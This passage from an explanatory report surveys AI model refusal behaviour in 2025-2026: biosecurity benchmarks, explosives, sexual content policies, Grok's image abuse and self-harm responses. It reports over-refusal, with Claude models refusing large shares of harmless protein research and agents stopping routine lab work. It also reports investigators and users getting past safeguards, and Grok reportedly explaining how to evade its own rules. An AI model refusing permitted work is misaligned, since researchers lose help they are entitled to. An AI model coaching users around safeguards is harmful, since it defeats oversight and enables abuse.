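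Refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 fell over the same weeks. In July, GPT-5.5's rate was more than 20 points below GPT-5's, although GPT-5.5 was still designated High. A designation therefore doesn't guarantee a particular refusal rate. A rate measured in May can be out of date by July, so comparisons between model generations depend heavily on when the models were tested.

The four strictest Claude models were weak on the same theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons. It accounted for 42% to 45% of the high-risk prompts these models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. A model that refuses 95% of prompts on average can therefore still refuse almost none on a particular subject.

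The common claim that models became stricter about biological and chemical weapons has much less support for chemical weapons. Marshall and colleagues included toxins, but SecureBio lists chemical weapons as a subject it has not yet covered. Weidener and colleagues' RefusalBench, the other large outside test, covers protein design. The evidence on chemical weapons comes mainly from the developers' designations and from classifiers that cover both fields.

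### Nineteen models on identical prompts

RefusalBench shows how much refusal rates varied across the industry at one point in time. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the 141 protein-design prompts described earlier, which pose 47 tasks at three levels of risk. Strict refusal rates, which don't count partial answers as refusals, ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from China's Moonshot AI.

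Such a range could reflect disagreement about which research is too risky. To check whether every model would refuse an indefensible request, Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 control prompts that openly ask for harmful help and mention no medical or defensive purpose. They argue that a well-calibrated model should refuse at least 95% of them. Eight of the 19 models met that threshold. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused one of 75 attempts (1.3%).

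| Model | Harmless protein | Dangerous pathogen | Most controlled | Control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 45.3% |
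| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

The flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all refused at least 96% of the control prompts. Their smaller models often refused fewer, with GPT-5.4 Mini at 10.7% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 45.3%. GPT-5.4 Mini's low rate is odd because it refused 42.1% of the research tasks with the most controlled targets. The grading may partly explain this. Three judge models graded the research prompts, but Weidener and colleagues graded the controls by searching the start of each answer for refusal phrases. That method can miss a safe completion, though it agreed with the judges 97.3% of the time in a check on 150 other answers.

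Only part of the industry therefore tightened. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 came out in late 2025, well after the first ASL-3 and High designations, and they barely refuse even the control prompts. Anyone who wants an answer can look for the most permissive model. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of their 398 high-risk prompts, and that asking five more models raised the total only to 388. According to SecureBio, open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind closed ones in capability. No open model refused even half of SecureBio's high-risk prompts.

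These counts overstate the danger to some extent because Marshall and colleagues recorded whether a model essentially provided the information the user requested, not whether that information was correct or would work in a laboratory.

How to read the table depends on what models should refuse, which is disputed. Weidener and colleagues calculate their main measure, Youden's J, as if models should refuse the tasks with the most controlled organisms and toxins. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores poorly by that standard, with a J of 0.13. But these prompts describe research tasks with a possible legitimate purpose, and Gemini fully complied with only 16% of them and partly helped with another 64%. If the control prompts are the standard, its J rises to 0.92, close to the best score in the test, Grok 4.20's 0.97. Claude Opus 4.7 gets 0.23 by either standard because it refuses so much harmless work.

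### The cost to legitimate research

Anthropic's own tests gave the first sign that models were refusing more benign requests. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, refused 0.23% of them, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic found that these refusals mainly concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, where more time to think sometimes made the model more cautious.

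Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of Weidener and colleagues' harmless protein tasks, compared with 0.23% of requests overall in Anthropic's test. Anthropic's test covers many kinds of request, most of them unrelated to weapons, whereas Weidener and colleagues tested only work that resembles the dangerous kind and sent it through Anthropic's API with its filters active. The low overall rate is therefore compatible with a researcher in one field having a third of her requests refused.

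Opus 4.6 behaved almost exactly like Opus 4.5, but the refusal rate on harmless tasks then rose to 76.6% with Opus 4.7. Weidener and colleagues counted a prompt as refused if the model declined it in most of its attempts. They found 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 refused and Opus 4.6 had answered, and none that Opus 4.6 had refused and Opus 4.7 answered. Of the 23, 21 concerned harmless human proteins. The refusal rate for the most dangerous tasks was already 100%. In a later test on their leaderboard, Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the harmless tasks. They had to replace two of the three judge models for that test, so the improvement is less certain than the earlier worsening.

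Anthropic's models refused about 10% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless protein but 84% of requests to design a harmless enzyme. Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a policy based on how directly an output could be used, but they can't rule out a simpler filter triggered by certain words.

Over-refusal was less severe on Marshall and colleagues' harmless prompts. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of them, and five models from OpenAI, Moonshot AI and xAI answered between 95.3% and 97.8%. The lowest rates were all from Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and the other strict Claude models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%. Most of the wrongly refused questions were close to dangerous subjects, which Marshall and colleagues interpret as poor judgement at the boundary rather than a general aversion to biology. Many of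 their harmless prompts are short conceptual questions, while Weidener and colleagues ask for working protocols. This probably explains much of the difference between the two tests, so students are likely to encounter fewer refusals than protein engineers.

Some laboratories use AI agents to carry out long analyses autonomously, and a refusal can stop the whole job. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, the bioengineer Patrick Boyle describes his daily experience of frontier AI in May 2026 as "one of frustration". LatchBio, a bioinformatics company, built a benchmark of such tasks, some routine and some with a hidden biological hazard. The 16 combinations of model and software it tested refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones, most often because the provider's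 filter stopped the request before the model had reasoned about it.

Developers can do better than this trade-off suggests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the high-risk prompts rose by 28 points, while its answer rate on harmless ones changed by no more than about two points. Grok 4.20 refused most of Weidener and colleagues' riskiest tasks and only 3% of the harmless ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November for a language model called Beam, reports that Beam refused 64.6% of Marshall and colleagues' high-risk prompts, the second-highest rate among 13 models, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. None of these models comes near the 95% refusal rate of Anthropic's strictest models, and nobody has yet shown a model that combines that rate with a low rate of over-refusal.

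Anthropic acknowledges that, to launch Fable 5 sooner, it prioritized classifiers that catch as much as possible and planned to make them more precise later. A false alarm is less disruptive in the apps, where the user still gets an answer from an older model, than in the API, where the default is to block the request.

### Conventional explosives

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both focus on catastrophic harm, and neither has a capability threshold for homemade bombs. OpenAI's framework sets High capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons and risks from autonomous AI. How a model responds to a request for help with a homemade bomb therefore depends on its ordinary refusal training and any general filters the developer runs.

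The developers' tables don't show whether models became stricter about explosives requests. Failures in OpenAI's row for violent illicit behaviour more than halved between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, but that row also covers violent roleplay, so the improvement could have happened without any change in how the models handle explosives requests.

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing agency of Congress, reported that its investigators had obtained attack-planning information from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, according to the news site MeriTalk (2026). The scenarios involved an explosive device and the electrical grid, so the investigation didn't test the safeguards for biology and chemistry. It also didn't measure compliance with direct requests, because all four systems had safeguards that at first blocked the investigators, who had to get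 around them. GAO accepted Anthropic's point that the investigators had run too few trials to compare the four systems.

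## Sexual content, fiction and graphic violence

Requests for sexual content and fiction vary widely, so the other half of the common summary, that newer models are looser about them, is too broad. A user may want an explicit scene between two invented adults, a gory battlefield chapter, a nude picture of a real classmate or a sexual story about a child. OpenAI has slightly relaxed its written rules on erotica and gore, tightened its rules on sexual content involving minors, and announced an erotic mode for ChatGPT that it has not released. xAI released permissive tools, and people used them to make enormous numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and apparent children.

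### OpenAI's rules on erotica and gore

In the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), which sets rules for its models, OpenAI told the models not to produce "Not Safe For Work" content, meaning content unsuitable for a conversation in a professional setting. This included erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. The models could help with creative writing only if the result was safe for work, so they could not write an explicit sex scene, even for a literary novel.

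OpenAI was already exploring whether it could responsibly allow such material "in age-appropriate contexts", according to a company comment beside the rule, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*.

In February 2025 OpenAI rewrote its *Model Spec* and split disallowed content into three groups. The strictest contains only sexual content involving minors, which the models must never produce. The middle group contains dangerous instructions and private personal data, which the models may translate or summarise if the user supplies the text, but may not otherwise generate. The most lenient group, "sensitive" content, includes erotica, extreme gore and scenes of illegal or non-consensual sex, which the models should avoid unless the context makes them appropriate, as creative work can.

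OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the rewrite as a commitment to the freedom to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. The press also read it as a loosening. A report carried by Slashdot described a notable shift, with ChatGPT now able to produce erotica and gore without warnings in the right context.

OpenAI's own example suggests a smaller change. When a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, OpenAI accepted either a plain refusal or a non-explicit story, and marked an explicit story as a violation. Yet a story is surely creative work. Perhaps OpenAI meant the exception for sexual material that serves a larger work, such as one scene in a novel, and not for a story written for the sex. The rule doesn't specify this, so whoever grades a model's answers has to decide. Graders have even more discretion over gore, for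 which the rule has no example.

OpenAI (2025) revised the rule again that October. It replaced "creative" with "artistic", which may narrow the exception slightly, and dropped the plain refusal from the acceptable answers to the train request. In the remaining acceptable answer, the model explains that it can't write explicit material and then tells a non-graphic version of the story. The revision therefore discouraged flat refusals, but an explicit version is still a violation.

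OpenAI also changed who can override the ban on erotica. In February the ban had "Platform" status, the same as the ban on sexual content involving minors, and neither users nor outside developers could lift it. By October the ban on sexual content involving minors had "Root" status, which nothing can override, and the ban on erotica had "System" status, which OpenAI can override through its own instructions to the model. The company could then allow erotica for verified adults without rewriting the rule for everyone.

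| Content | May 2024 | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotica between fictional adults | Not allowed; creative writing had to be safe for work | Allowed in appropriate contexts, including creative ones; explicit version of the train story not allowed | Same, with "artistic" in place of "creative" |
| Graphic violence in fiction | Extreme gore not allowed | Extreme gore allowed in appropriate contexts, including creative ones | Same, with "artistic" in place of "creative" |
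| Sexual images of real people | No separate rule; the general ban on erotica applied | Sexual deepfakes and revenge porn ruled out even for a future adult mode | Same |
| Sexual content involving minors | No separate rule; the bans on erotica and illegal activity applied | Never allowed, even to transform a user's text | Same, with an explicit mention of fiction |

### Rules at Anthropic, Google and xAI

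The other three developers' written rules from 2025 differ most on erotica. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited users from creating sexually explicit content with Claude, including erotic chat and depictions of sex acts. Its rules on violence mainly concerned threats, incitement and extremism, so a violent novel fit the policy much more easily than an erotic one.

Google banned the use of its models for pornography or sexual gratification, but reserved the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, a list similar to OpenAI's. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app also discouraged gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional, which made its written policy on gore one of the stricter ones.

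xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. It had no general ban on erotica about invented adults. The company also publishes the system prompts for its chatbot Grok, meaning the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Virginia's attorney general, who sued over Grok in November 2026, cites these prompts in his complaint. According to Head Topics' *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk companies over Grok AI sexualized images*, the complaint says that they told Grok to assume good intent, put minimal restrictions on sexual content and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage.

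If the complaint is right about the prompts, they undermine xAI's own policy, because a model that gives users the benefit of the doubt about a character's age will sometimes write or draw a sexualised child, which the policy forbids.

### Sexual content involving minors

OpenAI has become stricter about sexual content involving minors. The 2024 draft of its Model Spec had no separate rule on the subject, and it told models never to refuse to transform or analyse material a user had supplied, "notwithstanding" the other rules. Read literally, this would have allowed a model to translate a sexual story about a child. The February 2025 version no longer allowed this.

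The October 2025 version explicitly covers fiction as well as fact. In one example, a user asks for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher. The model should refuse, but it may offer a non-sexual story about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences. OpenAI also allows non-graphic discussion in sex education and in people's accounts of their own abuse. ChatGPT can therefore help a novelist write about child abuse as long as the text doesn't sexualise the child.

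Other restrictions depend on the user's age rather than the character's. OpenAI trains its models not to engage in romantic roleplay with users it believes are under 18, and it limits those users' exposure to sexual content and graphic violence. On 18 August 2026 it began rolling out a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers and said it would try to enrol them automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). In OpenAI's tests against the teen rules, published that month, GPT-5.5 Instant had a failure rate of 11.2% on sexual content and GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 2.9%, although OpenAI found no statistically significant difference overall between the new models and the GPT-5.5 versions.

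In November 2026 OpenAI added measures against child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a user who asks ChatGPT for CSAM now sees a warning and a referral to specialist support, followed by a 24-hour suspension. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, which draws on OpenAI's help pages, instead reports that OpenAI suspends accounts only in some cases and has set no standard period.

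The warnings apply to personal accounts on the web and in the mobile apps, but not yet to business and education accounts, voice mode or the desktop apps. They don't change the model, which OpenAI had already trained to refuse these requests, so a test through a developer account would probably not detect the warnings.

OpenAI also built an image classifier with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, so each flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive ($1/0.52 \approx 1.9$). Its main benefit is that human reviewers see fewer harmless images, but the result doesn't mean that it misses fewer abusive ones. OpenAI is offering the classifier to selected organisations first.

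### ChatGPT's adult mode

Much of the belief that limits on sexual content loosened comes from a product that OpenAI announced and then postponed. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT would "treat adult users like adults" and allow erotica for people who had verified their age. He aimed to launch the feature in December, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). He also said it would not turn ChatGPT into a porn generator.

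OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT's adult mode in December. Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* that Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo that month and told staff to concentrate on the core ChatGPT experience. An OpenAI executive then gave the first quarter of 2026 as the new target.

Adult mode depended on telling adults from children. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced a worldwide age prediction system, which estimates whether an account belongs to a minor and, if so, restricts sexual and violent content. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reported that some adults complained it had classed them as teenagers. That mistake annoys adults, but with an adult mode in place, classing a child as an adult could give the child access to erotica, so the system would have to be much better at avoiding that error.

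On 9 March OpenAI confirmed a further delay and gave no new date. Its spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personalisation. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI put the mode on indefinite hold soon afterwards.

Priorities may not be the whole explanation. Thubron reports that investors were worried about the mode while xAI was under legal pressure over Grok's sexualised images. Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had opposed it. OpenAI later fired her for what it described as sex discrimination, which she denies, and said her opposition to the mode was not the reason. OpenAI was also dropping other consumer projects, including the video app Sora, to focus on business products, which fits its stated reason.

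*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported on 6 September that ChatGPT's adult-content mode still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions still applied to people who asked for erotic content. Later news coverage has not reported a launch, so the mode still seems to be on hold. OpenAI has discussed a looser policy for more than two years without putting it into effect.

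### What models write when users ask for mature fiction

Models can be stricter or looser than their developer's rules. OpenAI acknowledged in February 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The public tests measure this difference poorly in fiction. None of those discussed here scores stories written for adults separately, and OpenAI's main measure detects differences in only one direction.

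That measure counts only policy violations, so a model that refuses a novelist's every request for a love scene, including permitted ones, scores 100%, the same as a model that writes the permitted scenes and refuses the forbidden ones.

OpenAI's August table does reflect when models allow too much, but its scores for sexual content show no steady trend. All six ChatGPT models failed more often on gore than on any of the other seven categories, possibly because the gore conversations were harder.

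Sol did worse than its predecessor on both sexual content and gore, but the extra system-level block that OpenAI describes in the August 2026 card covers only graphic erotic content. For gore, OpenAI mentions additional protections only for users who may be under 18. As a result, adults probably see more of Sol's excessive gore than of its excessive sexual content, and ChatGPT is probably stricter about sexual content than Sol's own score suggests.

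Older evidence also fits a limited loosening. In Xie and colleagues' test, GPT-4o had become more willing to give advice about adult topics but not to produce explicit content. OpenAI's rules draw a similar distinction. A model breaks them if it refuses a plain question about how intercourse works or writes explicit sex into the train story.

Evidence that models refuse legitimate novelists is mostly anecdotal. In *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user accuses the company of sterilising art. When the user asked ChatGPT about the adult mode, it answered that it would never allow explicit content again, despite Altman's announcement. That answer is weak evidence about future policy, because a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of its developer's plans. The title's complaint is partly right, since the rules allow sensitive content in artistic work.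 But they don't allow explicit detail in a story like the one on the train, so OpenAI intended some of the refusals that annoy users.

The method that Weidener and colleagues used for protein design would suit fiction. A tester could write prompts for matched versions of a scene, such as a love scene that stops before the sex, an explicit one within a literary novel, and an explicit one with no story around it, and do the same for a killing. Running these prompts on successive models would show whether newer models write more of what the policy permits, more of what it forbids, or both. Without such a test, the best-supported reading is that OpenAI's models have loosened much less than its announcements have.

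### Grok's image tools

xAI had marketed Grok from the outset as willing to answer "spicy" questions that most other AI systems reject. In the summer of 2025 it added animated companions to the Grok app, among them a flirtatious anime character, Ani, and then a "spicy" setting for its image and video generator. In December 2025 it opened image generation and editing to all users, according to Virginia's lawsuit.

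People could now tag Grok in a public post on X and ask it to alter someone's photograph. Many asked it to undress women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok generated and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, or roughly 190 a minute (Tom's Guide, *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*). About 23,000 of the images, or one in 130, appeared to depict children.

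These figures are estimates of scale, not counts of illegal images. "Sexualised" is also a broad term. According to Shrivastava, researchers who analysed thousands of the pictures found that a large share depicted people in bikinis or underwear. The figures don't give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many requests Grok refused. They also don't establish that xAI's model had become more compliant than its predecessor, since opening the tool to everyone could have produced as many images with no change in the model.

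Governments responded quickly. Malaysia and Indonesia said they would temporarily block Grok, and other governments opened or expanded inquiries. xAI responded in January by restricting the image tools to paying subscribers, which Virginia says merely made the abuse profitable. In mid-January the company announced that it had blocked images of real people in revealing clothing where such images are illegal.

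Virginia alleges that, despite the new limits, users could still make the images in Grok's standalone app and on its website. In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the prompt stated that they had not consented, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. This is better evidence about the model than the January totals, because the journalists made direct requests that stated the lack of consent, and Grok fulfilled at least some of them after xAI had announced its restrictions.

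SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI that same month. In July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). SpaceX renamed xAI SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. On 23 November Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over the Grok images, suing SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence under state consumer protection laws.

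*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that SpaceX Super Intelligence blames the images on "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool, and that the company says it tightened protections promptly. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that the company removed industry-standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product.

Some of the evidence supports the company. Virginia itself alleges that users traded jailbreak prompts, instructions written to defeat a model's limits, and that the company was slow to respond. But Reuters did not need jailbreak prompts, and a company that advertises a spicy mode should expect requests for nudity. Investigators in Jones's office also reported that Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes told users how to get around them. No court has yet tested these allegations.

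Both states want court orders to stop the practices. Virginia also wants the companies to give up any profits from them and pay a penalty for each wilful violation.

The British MP Jess Asato has brought a separate case, in which she says that Grok users created sexualised pictures of her. SpaceX Super Intelligence disputes the claim, on the grounds that an AI image does not violate anyone's privacy if it is plainly made up. That defence would be of little use against Virginia and Oregon, whose claims depend on how the companies designed Grok and what they told consumers about its safeguards.

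## Self-harm and mental distress

Refusing to talk to someone who has just said they want to die can do more harm than refusing to write a love scene, because it can leave that person alone at a dangerous moment. Developers therefore don't want models to flatly refuse when a user brings up suicide or self-harm. Anthropic trains its Claude models to respond to distress with empathy and to point people to helplines, mental health professionals, or friends and family they trust. OpenAI told reporters that it trains ChatGPT to do much the same, according to TRT World's *ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Claude and ChatGPT should both still withhold details of methods.

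A compliance rate is a poor measure of how well a model responds to users at risk of self-harm. If a user asks how to hurt themselves more severely, a model that gives instructions has complied. A model that replies only "I can't help with that" has refused, but so has one that asks whether the user is safe, gives a crisis line and urges them to tell someone. OpenAI's policy score doesn't distinguish these two refusals either, since a curt refusal breaks no rule.

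Many of these conversations include no harmful request. A user may describe voices that send secret messages, or say that ChatGPT is their only friend. The danger is that the model goes along with the delusion or encourages the dependence, so testers grade its behaviour rather than whether it fulfils a request. OpenAI has also used the word "compliant" here, to mean that the model followed the company's desired behaviour, so a higher figure is better. A failure rate is the share of responses that fell short of the tester's own standard, and standards differ greatly between testers.

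### The update of October 2025

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Worlab's *OpenAIs new open-source prompts take aim at sexual content for teens* (2026) calls the suit the industry's first wrongful death case. The family blames lax safety policies and ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

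On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to recognise and support people in distress. The lawsuit may have hastened the update but can't be its only cause, because OpenAI had written in the GPT-5 system card before the lawsuit, when the model launched in August, that it was working on better tests for emotional distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped with the update, working on how ChatGPT recognises signs of distress, responds with care and guides people towards real-world help.

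OpenAI also created two test sets. The mental health set covers conversations in which a user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. The emotional reliance set covers unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. When someone treats the model as their main emotional support, the desired answer encourages contact with other people and professional help, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*.

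| Test | Score, 15 August model | Score, 3 October model | Failures, August | Failures, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 | 72.7% | 7.4% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 | 49.3% | 2.4% |

The two new tests show by far the largest gains, but those gains are the easiest to discount. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, then ran them retrospectively on the August model, which was therefore almost certain to score low. The August model was also held to a standard that OpenAI was still developing when it trained the model. Failures on the self-harm tests fell by a little under half, a smaller gain but better evidence of a real change, because those tests already existed.

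OpenAI says the update reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. None of the four rows shows a fall in that range, so the claim must be based on other measurements. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports some of them. Its figures for psychosis and mania (27% to 92%) and emotional reliance (50% to 97%) match the table, but its figure for suicide and self-harm (77% to 91%) matches neither self-harm row and probably comes from a different set of conversations.

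After the update, results improved in twelve of the thirteen categories in the addendum, including sexual exploitation, where failures fell from 21.5% to 9.0%. Results for extremism got slightly worse. Some of the improvement on self-harm may therefore have come from general safety training rather than the work with clinicians.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. With roughly 800 million users at the time, that came to 1.2 million people a week.

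### Simulated conversations in 2026

OpenAI's standard tests grade only the model's final answer in a fixed conversation. A model can pass them and still break policy after an hour of pressure. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards are less effective in extended conversations, according to Aggregoctt's *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. In its August 2026 card, OpenAI therefore also reported tests in which an adversarial simulated user reacts to each reply. Graders check every message from the model, and the score is the share that doesn't break policy.

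On self-harm, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.816, GPT-5.5 Instant 0.839, and its May update 0.852. The June update scored 0.967, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.901 and the smaller Luna 0.911. Sol's drop reversed 0.066 of the 0.151 gained since GPT-5.3 Instant.

A share of messages can make the problem look smaller than it is for a person in a long conversation. If each message passes with probability $s$, independently of the others, the chance that a conversation with $n$ replies includes at least one bad one is

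$$1 - s^n.$$

For ten replies this gives 29% for the June update and 65% for Sol. The real figures are probably lower, because bad replies tend to cluster in the same conversations. Still, a fall of a few points per message can mean many more conversations with at least one bad reply.

OpenAI calls Sol's drop statistically significant. It also says it saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance when it tested the model with live users. Both results could be right, since most people don't press a chatbot the way an adversarial simulation does. But OpenAI didn't publish the size of the live experiment or the rates it observed, so outsiders can't tell how small an increase it could have detected. The company said it would keep monitoring and investigate the difference.

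Sol's score on the standard self-harm test barely changed, from 0.937 to 0.934, so the decline appeared only in multi-turn conversations. By October, the GPT-6 models also scored worse than their predecessors on OpenAI's standard test for adults.

Scores for the other two subjects changed much less. In the mental health conversations, Sol failed on 1.9% of messages, compared with 0.9% for the June update. In those on emotional reliance, it failed on 3.9%, compared with 1.1%. OpenAI did not find either difference significant.

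### OpenAI's tests for users under 18

OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it believes are minors, including on eating disorders, emotional reliance and access to age-restricted goods. It trains the model not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships and, when teenagers seem to need support, to encourage them to talk to parents, teachers or counsellors. The August 2026 card was the first to report separate tests of these rules. The table gives failure rates for everything except sexual content.

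| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 (June update) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 36.3% | 36.5% | 19.2% | 19.0% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 29.5% | 27.5% | 13.5% | 14.3% |
| Gore | 21.1% | 16.8% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 7.3% | 6.3% | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| Self-harm | 4.2% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |

The failure rate on eating disorders nearly halved, falling 17 points to about one in five, which was the highest of any category in the table. Yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences between the new models and the GPT-5.5 versions, which is surprising for a change this large. Either the test set is small or the old and new models each failed on many conversations that the other handled correctly.

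In September OpenAI said in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra applied age limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. In October the ChatGPT versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna did worse than their predecessors on several under-18 tests. Within three months OpenAI had reported two rounds of gains and then losses on its rules for teenagers, though Astra was a different model from the two that declined.

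### Claude with and without its system prompt

Anthropic publishes three scores for suicide and self-harm, which measure how often the model gives a harmless answer to a single potentially risky message, how often it refuses a single benign message, and how often it responds appropriately in a conversation of several turns. The third comes closest to measuring the supportive answer that developers want.

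Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the two forms of the model that Anthropic released in June 2026. When tested on single messages without a system prompt, they gave harmless answers to 99.67% and 99.34% of risky messages, respectively, and refused none of the benign ones. In longer conversations, they responded appropriately only a little over half the time.

| Model | Developer API, no system prompt | Claude.ai, with system prompt |
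|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (±13) | Not available there |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (±14) | Not available there |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |

Anthropic describes the API results for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as a regression from Mythos Preview. The margins of error overlap, so the numbers alone don't establish a regression. But its policy experts also read the conversations and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall than both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

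The clearest change for the worse was that Mythos 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker. Clinicians disagree about this advice, and nobody has shown that it reduces the urge. Mythos 5 also more often named a diagnosis, such as depression, that the user had not mentioned. Like Mythos Preview, it sometimes endorsed self-harm as an effective way of coping, or agreed with users who wanted to avoid professional help. It responded better to expressions of hopelessness, more reliably acknowledging the feeling without endorsing the belief, whereas Mythos Preview had sometimes agreed with statements such as "nothing will change".

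Anthropic rewrote the system prompt on Claude.ai, its consumer service, to address each fault. Fable 5 scored 58% without the prompt and 96% with it. The rewrite reduced the substitute suggestions and the unrequested diagnoses, and partly fixed the model's agreement with avoiding help. It did less to reduce the endorsement of self-harm as a coping method, which Anthropic said it would consider addressing through training in later models. The 96% may also overstate the improvement, because Anthropic wrote the new instructions in response to faults found in its own testing.

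A 38-point gap between two settings of one model is larger than most differences between generations. Claude.ai is only for adults, but other companies build products on the API, and they get the weaker behaviour unless they write comparable instructions, which Anthropic encourages them to do.

On eating disorders, Mythos 5 gave harmless answers to 97.88% of risky messages on the API, up from 95.90% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's reviewers judged it slightly better in conversation. However, it more often cited body and calorie figures after users disclosed restrictive eating, mostly to persuade them that the pattern was disordered. Anthropic also notes that the model on the API may still refer people to an eating disorder helpline that has closed. A grader who only checks for a referral would miss this error.

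According to Nield's *I Analyzed the Seven Biggest AI Chatbots*, Google describes similar protections for minors in Gemini, including limits on conversations about eating disorders and a guard against emotional dependence. Google's model cards don't report separate scores for these protections.

### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's simulated children

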